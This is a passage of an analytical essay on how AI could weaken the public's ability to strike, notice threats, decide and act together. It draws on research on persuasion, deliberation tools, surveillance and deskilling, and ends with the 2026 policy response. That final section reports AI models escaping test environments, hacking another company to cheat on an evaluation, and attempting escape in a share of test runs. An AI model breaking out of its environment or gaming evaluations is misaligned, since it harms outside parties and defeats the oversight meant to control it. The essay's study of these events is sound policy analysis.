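The strike no longer costs more than the pension once machines can do 80% of the work, or 60% if only half of the workers join. People would therefore lose this leverage well before machines could do everything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour's share of American output stayed around 60% for more than a century. Machines could not produce the other 40% alone, because most still need operators, drivers and repair crews, so a general strike today would stop far more than 60% of production. In the autumn of 1978, striking oil workers, a tiny part of Iran's labour force, helped to bring down the Shah. Oil output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 1 million by the end of the year. An automated economy might similarly depend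 on a few thousand technicians. They would have enormous leverage, but the rest of the public would have to hope that they used it for everyone.

Growth complicates the result. Suppose automation makes the country ten times richer, so that machines produce 9,800 and people still produce 200. A three-month strike still reduces output by 50, the same amount as the pension, but that is now 0.5% of output instead of 5%. The government can easily withstand the strike or afford the pension. But sharing power would mean giving people a say over the 9,800 units the machines produce each year, and whoever controls the machines has a stronger reason to refuse that than to refuse any pension. So people might find it easier to get money from such a government than to get a say in how it is run.

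### Stronger states and weaker publics

Automation would have two effects on mobilization that are easy to confuse. The same machines could let a state redirect more resources without asking anyone and leave the public less able to compel the state to act.

| What people supply | What the state could do with machines instead | What people could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Fight or keep order without recruits | Refuse to serve or to fire |
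| Workers | Switch production without hiring and retraining millions | Stop production by striking |
| Taxes on wages | Collect most revenue from a few owners of machines | Threaten to withhold much revenue |
| Officials | Carry out orders with a small staff | Delay, leak or resign in protest |

Even before computers existed, according to Harrison, Stalin's collective farms increased the state's reserve capacity by taking away peasants' power to withhold food.

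In an emergency, a government with automated factories could make vaccines or build flood defences much faster than one that has to find and train workers. But some emergencies need cooperation that machines can't supply. In a pandemic, a government would still depend on people to keep apart.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, said that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon currently needs many people to cooperate. This limits what a leader can do that most people would find abhorrent. Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit. She also expects most people to lose the one valuable thing that nobody can easily seize from them, their labour.

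### Would states still need their citizens?

Kulveit and colleagues think that a state's need for its people may have done more than elections to make it serve them. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education. Both became democracies after about two generations.

Schooling may be a less clear example. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. Rulers who need people may try to control them rather than bargain with them.

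*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI would loosen three ties between governments and their citizens. As AI produces more of the economy's output, the government collects less tax from wages and has less reason to care whether people are skilled or productive. As machines take over police and military work, the government no longer has to keep on good terms with the families its soldiers come from, and a machine can't refuse an order as a conscript can. In Leipzig in 1989, much depended on whether the security forces would act against the protesters. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, people may find it harder to use the law against the state. Even without competition from rivals, governments would have reasons to automate, because machines are cheaper than officials and don't form factions.

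Governments could respond to the loss of wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. This would solve poverty but leave people more dependent on the government's goodwill, because the state could threaten to stop the payments and they would have little to withhold in return.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and agrees with most of the argument, doubts that taxes matter so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he mentions the 47% of Americans who, the American politician Mitt Romney complained, paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people have influence more because their work is needed and because they can strike or rebel.

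von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from research on how democracies arose and survived. Elites shared power when economic growth made sharing less costly to them, when they needed soldiers and money for wars, and when industry needed educated workers. Automation could weaken each of these reasons. But citizens might keep some protection if governments still had to tax them to pay for wars, and cheap drones might spread to groups outside the state and make revolt more dangerous to rulers again. The review has no new data, and it acknowledges that democracy is too recent and its cases too few for confident generalisations.

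The review also doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind democracy, since countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That seems hasty, because unarmed crowds can also frighten a government. In the Swing Riots of 1830 and 1831, English farm workers smashed threshing machines. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

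The end of the mass army offers a partial test of the theory. The number of democracies rose from about 40 in 1974 to about 120 in 2000. More recently many have weakened, and von Knebel cites a count of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023. This long delay is hard to explain if democracy depended mainly on the need for soldiers, because it should then have declined after about 1970. Either other needs, such as the need for skilled workers, took over, or rights can survive for decades after the reasons for granting them have gone. We can't yet tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because no state has stopped needing workers.

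Military technology alone is a poor guide as well. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that guns strengthened democracy by making ordinary men useful in battle, and that drones and robot soldiers could undo this. One reader objected that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe became democratic. Another doubted that robots could hold territory, arguing that no number of them could secure a mine against a hostile local population unless the government was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. But governments have sometimes been prepared to do that, and they had more reason to hold back when they needed the population's labor.

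### Votes, property and loyal machines

People might keep considerable influence even if nobody needed their labour, because they would still have votes. American pensioners seldom strike and don't serve in the army, but politicians are very reluctant to cut their benefits. This is good evidence that political power doesn't always follow economic usefulness. However, pensioners live in a country whose courts, police and tax offices depend on people of working age, many of them the pensioners' own children. So we can't tell from their case how much influence votes would give people if almost nobody's labour were needed.

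Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that Americans would never accept losing the vote. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep it, but thought elections might end up deciding little. She imagined parties choosing their candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Candidates would compete to offer the largest state payments, and voters would be content because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment. Voters in this scenario keep their exercised control over one question, the size of the payment, but lose their latent control over most others.

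They would also have property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. But it grants that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. In the United States, the richest tenth of households already own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, so someone with shares but no job and no influence over the government relies on the government to respect their ownership.

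Another reply is that if everyone had an AI system that faithfully served their interests, it could manage their money, warn them of danger and negotiate for them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people could then keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with, as long as they saved enough. But a negotiator needs something to bargain with. An excellent lawyer can help a tenant use every right in the lease, but can't make the landlord need the tenant. A loyal AI could be very valuable to people who start with savings or legal rights, but it would have much less to work with when helping people who start with only their labour.

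Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who also works on AI safety, doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control in this way. According to a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they see a real problem but not an existential threat in itself. Roger thinks power is more likely to concentrate in some humans. He argues that shareholders would still own the companies and politicians would still command the state, and if their AI systems reported honestly, they would notice a disaster coming and change course. This assumes that AI systems don't get strong property rights of their own before people can trust them, and that the great powers avoid a war they would risk everything to win.

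*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, when their own advisers could tell them what was happening. It argues that such a small group should be able to reach an agreement. Elite coordination worked well for the central banks in 2008, but the world wars weaken the argument, because a small number of leaders failed to prevent them.

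Bales sees a large difference between these outcomes, because humanity isn't disenfranchised as long as any human still makes decisions. The difference is much smaller for most people's latent control, because a public that can't strike, refuse to serve or win a meaningful election has lost its power over its rulers, whether they are machines or a few hundred people. The critics have a good case against the claim that every human would lose control, but they largely concede that most people could.

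### People who fight back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that because the change would be gradual, people could deal with its problems as they appeared. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the related complaint that the gradual scenarios treat society as passive. They include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby for more automation, but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or autonomy form movements, and those whose living depends on AI form rival ones. Conflict between them could redirect or reverse the process, perhaps before the most capable systems exist, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened.

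Jedlička also expects the path to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and may absorb job losses with less turmoil, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. This makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries that give up AI's economic benefits may fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful states could be those whose people have the least influence.

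The criticism is fair, since a forecast about society shouldn't assume that nobody will object. But Jedlička's historical examples show resistance more clearly than success. Though the government needed workers in general, it could do without the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811. It sent about 12,000 troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factory owners kept installing the machines.

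Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when about 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days. Under their new contract, a studio can't credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. Jedlička thinks that skilled professionals like these may organise more effectively than earlier workers whose jobs were at risk. The screenwriters also had good timing, because the studios could not yet produce shows without them.

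## How AI could affect noticing, deciding and acting together

The screenwriters could use their power to stop production because they saw early what AI might do to their work, agreed on demands, and had a union that could call them all out on strike on the same day. Even people whom no machine can replace are powerless if they can't notice a threat, decide what to do about it and act together. AI could weaken or strengthen each of these abilities, whatever it does to jobs.

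### News from a chatbot

A small but growing share of people now get news from chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people worldwide did so every week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. In 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. If these users describe their habits accurately, a little under half of them regularly open the original source.

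AI chatbots answer most questions about the news correctly. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in February 2026. Four of the six got more than 90% right. Accuracy was only 79% in Hindi, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When the researchers added a false detail to a question, chatbots that had scored 88% or more fell to between 19% and 70%.

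Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The finding that the chatbots relied on different sources for the same events may matter more for collective action. When half the country watches the same television bulletin about a disaster, viewers know that others have heard the news too. A private answer doesn't provide this shared knowledge. Two neighbours who ask different chatbots about a chemical leak may both get accurate answers, but neither will know how worried the other is.

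AI can also help people notice dangers sooner. On 31 December 2019 the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports in dozens of languages, warned its clients about unusual cases of pneumonia in Wuhan. But an earlier warning helps only if someone acts on it, and most governments did little in February even though they had been warned by then.

### Persuasion by sheer quantity

Whoever controls a persuasive AI system could use it to hide a danger or to invent one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

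| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

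An earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people shows why this could harm public understanding. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 checkable claims in a chat of a few minutes. About 30% of these, or six or seven claims, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect on people's opinions remained.

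But the falsehoods don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more convincing. An accurate system might therefore persuade just as well. Other researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gives people some protection.

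All these participants were paid. Few people would otherwise spend ten minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot, so the effect on a real electorate is probably much smaller. But it could grow if people start discussing politics with the chatbots they already use for other things.

### Less time to decide

Even well-informed people need time to reach a joint decision. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI systems could eventually do ten years of AI research in one. Suppose a danger takes ten years to go from the first warning to the point of no return, and a legislature needs three years to agree on a response. The legislature has seven years to spare. If the danger develops ten times faster and the legislature still needs three years, it will agree two years too late.

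Financial markets have already faced events that move too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. On 6 May 2010, as automated programs traded with one another, the main American share index fell by about 9% and then regained most of the loss within minutes. At the worst moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause was triggered by a rule that people had chosen well before that day. Such rules let people control events that happen at machine speed, but only if somebody has foreseen the danger.

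AI could also let the public force a decision sooner. In some countries, citizens can put a law to a popular vote without the government's permission if they collect enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to draft the legal text and organise the collection of signatures, work that used to need lawyers and a large organisation. He fears that rich groups will use the same tools to fake a popular movement, and that votes will come before anyone has debated the question. His main example is an imaginary campaign in 2029, so this is a warning rather than a finding. He proposes a compulsory waiting period between the signatures and the vote.

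### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to help people decide with AI is a system from Google DeepMind that takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
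2. A language model drafts many statements that the group as a whole might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots, holds an election among the drafts and shows the group the best ones.
5. The members vote and criticise the winner, and the system goes through the process again with their criticisms.

The simulated election favours compromise. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age for all elections, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to start with local elections. If the other four rank local elections second, that option beats each alternative head to head by three votes to two, although only one person put it first.

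In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no preference. The system wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. Group members' views also moved closer together.

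Later work has concentrated on the limitations of the Habermas Machine. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back, so human attention limits how many can take part. It explores letting an AI representative deliberate for each person. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. People who distrust AI may also avoid discussions it runs.

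For a society in a crisis, the larger gap is between agreeing on a statement and accepting a decision. The participants had nothing to lose by approving a well-written paragraph about the voting age. At the climate talks in Antalya, governments understood each other's positions well but disagreed because their interests conflicted. This kind of mediator would help most where people agree more than they realise.

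### Crowds under surveillance

Acting together often begins with a few people who go first, and AI makes them easier for the police to find. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police saw photographs of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used facial recognition to find him and ruled that this had violated his rights.

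In Granovetter's crowd of 100, each person joins only after all the bolder ones have. If the police detain the ten boldest people beforehand, the other 90 are just as angry, but each is waiting for at least ten others, so nobody protests. Someone might still start the protest on impulse, but that is less likely where cameras can identify protesters.

The best statistical evidence comes from China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest. Where they had bought more, the conditions that usually bring protesters out, such as good weather, later led to less unrest. But surveillance has not made protest impossible, even in one of the most closely watched countries in the world. In 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic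 controls.

AI might also help people to join in. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. In their second experiment, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the conversations that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. So AI can apparently get people to act on views they already hold, at least when the action is as easy and safe as signing a petition.

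A trusted system could go further and ask people in confidence how many others would have to march before they did. If everyone is waiting for one other person, it could tell them all to come at noon. But the police would want the list of people willing to march.

### Skills that fade

People who hand a task to a machine may lose the ability to do it themselves. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and their colleagues published a study of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics had begun using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations that the doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

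This looks like a rapid loss of skill among experienced doctors, but the study was not a randomized trial, and something else may have changed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. They were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Tired doctors or healthier patients could explain part of the fall. Deskilling within months is plausible and worth testing properly.

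Kulveit and colleagues describe how a profession can lose skills even before it adopts AI. If students expect AI to take over the profession, fewer train for it, and employers stop paying for training. The resulting shortage of skilled people is another reason to automate.

DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* extends the concern to citizenship. It compares listening, giving reasons and working through disagreement to muscles that weaken without exercise. It borrows a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer, who calls a tool complementary if the skill remains when you take the tool away, and competitive if it doesn't. For example, people who have trained on an abacus can often calculate without one. By that standard, software that translates a citizens' assembly does little harm to its members' skills, but software that does their reasoning for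 them could do a lot.

Practising with AI can also improve skills, as it has for players of the board game Go. After about eight hours with an AI coach, the elite debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Systems that are costly to switch off

Hendrycks and his co-authors think dependence on AI could become irreversible. As businesses compete to automate, supply chains become too complicated for people to run, and the people who once ran them forget how. Switching the systems off then becomes too expensive, just as switching off the electricity grid would be.

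People also put up with more harm from a system when it is harder to stop using. If a hospital can replace a faulty scheduling system in a day, its managers will do so at the first serious error. They will tolerate much worse errors if replacing it would mean cancelling a month of operations, even though they have the same legal right to switch it off.

Ordinary software already causes this kind of dependence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. They could do that because the old switches were still there and they knew how to use them.

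The comparison with the grid offers some hope, because grid operators can disconnect one district without blacking out the country. People could likewise keep AI systems separate enough to replace one at a time. This would make the systems somewhat less efficient every day, to prepare for an emergency that may never happen.

### The price of insurance

Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely the emergency is. Suppose each decade has an independent 10% chance of a crisis that only a broad collective response could contain. The chance of at least one such crisis in a century is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

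| Chance of such a crisis per decade | Chance of none in 30 years | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 10% |
| 5% | 86% | 40% |
| 10% | 73% | 65% |
| 20% | 51% | 89% |

The middle column shows why disuse is poor evidence that a capacity is unnecessary. Even if the chance of needing it is 20% per decade, a generation has about an even chance of never needing it.

But insurance has value only if it pays out, and collective responses often fail. If this one would work a quarter of the time, the chance of a useful rescue is 2.5% per decade and about 22% per century. If maintaining the capacity costs 0.1% of output a year, or 1% of a year's output per decade, a rescue would have to save more than 40% of a year's output to justify the expense. That is about twice what governments provided in economic support during the COVID-19 pandemic. The insurance argument therefore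 justifies paying for protection against very large disasters, but not preserving every skill that machines replace. It justifies spending more if AI makes such disasters more likely.

### A reserve nobody would have used

Some people will object that losing a reserve capacity doesn't matter if nobody would ever have used it, for example because the next hundred years turn out to be calm. But nobody can know that in advance, just as a driver can't know in January whether they will need car insurance that year. The objection is harder to answer if people would have been too divided or frightened to use the capacity even in a crisis, because losing it would then make no difference whether or not a crisis came.

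Some philosophers define freedom as non-domination, a view Pettit has done much to revive. They hold that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in your life as they please, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably and never receive an unwelcome order, but is still unfree because everything depends on the master's mood. The slave therefore has good reason to keep the master happy. A public that can no longer remove or restrain those who govern it would be in a similar position, even if they governed well for a century.

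Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival view of freedom, answer that the loss of freedom depends on how likely the interference is. They would see little loss if the master were certain never to interfere. But people can rarely be that certain about a master, and still less about the master's heirs. The more serious limit is that the non-domination reply applies only to powers people really have. The fourteen flat owners had such a power to lose, but a population that could never have coordinated against its rulers was already at their mercy, so AI could not take that power away from it.

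### Why nobody would notice

The flat owners could have read about the sale in the property register, but no register records a society's ability to act together, and a society could lose that ability without any change in what people do in an ordinary week. Similarly, a patient at one of the Polish clinics would have noticed nothing unusual, because any loss of skill would show only when a doctor worked without AI, and only to someone tracking the results.

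Kulveit and colleagues add that prosperity could hide people's loss of influence. Incomes might rise quickly while people's share of economic decisions shrank, and the usual statistics would show only the growth. They also observe that people find it hard to appreciate how much institutions depend on human participation, because nobody has ever lived without it. Elections, petitions and consultations could continue even as people lost influence.

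### Testing what people could still do

People have to remove a tool to find the hidden loss of skill. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues did this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and working out what to do next, which a test of only manual flying would have missed.

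Organisations can test themselves in the same way by running a hospital ward, a port or a tax office without its AI systems for a day. One success is weak evidence. Even a fallback that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of passing ten tests in a row. The tests also have to be unannounced, since staff who know the date will prepare.

Drills can also test whether institutions coordinate. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. Although the government had not put all the recommendations into effect when COVID-19 arrived, the exercise had found weaknesses more than three years earlier.

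Between drills, governments and researchers could track simpler indicators of dependence.

| Ability | What to measure | A worrying trend |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | How many people rely on the same few AI systems for news, and how many check the sources | Fewer people check |
| Deciding | Time from first warning to decision, compared with the time the danger takes to grow | Dangers grow faster than institutions decide |
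| Acting | How many people can do an essential job without AI, and when they last did it | The only qualified people are close to retirement |
| Switching off | Time and cost of replacing a system or running without it | Replacement takes longer every year |

None of these measures the public's power over its own government, and nobody can safely rehearse an uprising. The closest thing to a rehearsal is an election that the government loses. The political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed counting a new democracy as secure once elections have peacefully transferred power twice. That is still a good test of whether voters can replace the people in office. But a country could pass it and its new government could then find that officials can't run the tax system or the army without AI systems that they neither understand nor know how to replace.

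## The response to AI so far

Governments have not yet put AI in charge of their tax offices and armies, so people can still steer its development if they manage to act together. A series of incidents in 2026 gave them a reason to try.

### From a break-in to a one-page pact

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). Hundreds of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had coordinated on a message board. Within three weeks Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed other break-ins by AI systems.

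Experts disagreed about how alarming this was. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) quotes a policy specialist who asked how a rural hospital could resist models that had defeated a well-protected technology company. Other analysts pointed out that testers had deliberately removed safeguards, and that the systems were pursuing goals people had given them. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which are not known to have done any real-world harm. That count means little without the number of tests. In an experiment whose task could be completed only by escaping, one Anthropic model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, a rate that would produce 15,000 attempts in a million runs.

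| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of both parties in Congress propose a "kill switch" law | 2 |
| 12 September | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower development | 53 |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign an accord on AI safety | 70 |
| 3 December | The six companies set dates for carrying it out | 135 |

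The September call to slow AI development came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, quickly agreed.

By mid-September President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could police themselves. Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company. The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised to use independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others.

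The accord gave no dates, so the companies and officials agreed on some in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the main ones. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

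### Did the break-in work as a focusing event?

The break-in was sudden and revealed that outsiders could suffer harm, so it fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But like the accident at Three Mile Island, it gave television little to show. Berkowitz says the debate entered the public mind in the second week of September, seven weeks after the disclosure, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. LaCasse notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources told the news site Semafor the resignation was the main reason three senators were working on a joint safety bill. AI safety seems to have needed a person to draw official attention, much as AIDS got more of it after Rock Hudson died.

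The first bill appeared two days after the disclosure, so it was almost certainly in preparation beforehand. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Another bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for risks that include loss of control. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

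The politics stream was not ready. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance, and Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their policy lunch that day. Some Democrats and safety campaigners opposed one of the leading bills because it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The incidents were focusing events that drew attention and promises, but Congress had passed no law in response when attention was highest. Later incidents may attract less attention. If companies find thousands of small escapes, people may come to see them as normal, as they do with unusual weather.

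### Letting outsiders in

The most concrete change so far is in outsiders' access to the AI companies. Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did, and Altman matched the offer the same day. In October Anthropic gave that kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups that let it remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

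One would expect wary rivals to begin cooperating this way. A company loses fairly little by letting outsiders in, even if no other company follows, so one company can go first. It can lose far more by slowing down, because customers and investors can move to a competitor. Companies sometimes slow down alone anyway. OpenAI announced in September that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides when those safeguards are good enough.

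A joint slowdown may also break competition law, because it requires competitors to agree to hold back a product. Amodei wanted a waiver from the American government, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. If such a suit succeeded, the companies' power to coordinate would be finkish, meaning that they would lose it by trying to use it. For now, though, the power is closer to being blocked than lost, because the government could remove the legal obstacle.

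### What governments have put in writing

The United States and China discussed AI twice in the autumn. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, the US Treasury secretary said in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government mentioned that agreement in its statements after the talks, and neither has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military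 AI* (2026).

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments did include this in their written accounts. The statement isn't binding either, but generals and diplomats can at least quote it to each other.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The first of these duties were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious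 incidents since January 2026. Several bills in Congress would override state laws of this kind.

### Who acted, and whether it changed anything

Very few people took part in these decisions. One president and six companies, all from a country with about 4% of the world's population, made the accord, and two governments held the talks. Singapore has proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety, the form governments chose for climate change in 1992, and developing countries have asked for a bigger say. Neither effort has yet won a vote for anyone outside the leading countries.

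Rivalry mostly worked against restraint. Johnson rejected a moratorium because the United States would "lose our edge to China". Because a real slowdown would have to overcome such rivalry, it would be much stronger evidence of a capacity to act together than wartime production was. Some calls for caution also involve rivalry, since a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop freely available models and concentrate power in Anthropic, and an Anthropic executive's list of requests to the government included blocking sales of advanced chips to China.

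The accord has probably not changed much yet. Seventeen days before signing it, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so it adds more for the other four signatories. Seven companies had made a similar promise to the Biden White House on 21 July 2023, exactly three years before OpenAI's disclosure, agreeing that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both documents. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI also agreed to let federal officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

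All of this needed the cooperation of a few dozen executives and officials. Skilled staff evidently have some leverage too, since one researcher influenced the debate by leaving. Everyone else played a part only if politicians were worried about them.

### Public concern and public action

There is some evidence that voters' worries influenced Trump. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans on 17–20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Congressional elections were six weeks away. Trump went from "hoax" to accord within about two weeks, as one would expect if those worries mattered. If they did, this would be a small case of Pettit's virtual control. But the companies' leaders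 were also asking for action, and it was easy to give both groups an accord that the companies could sign without changing their plans.

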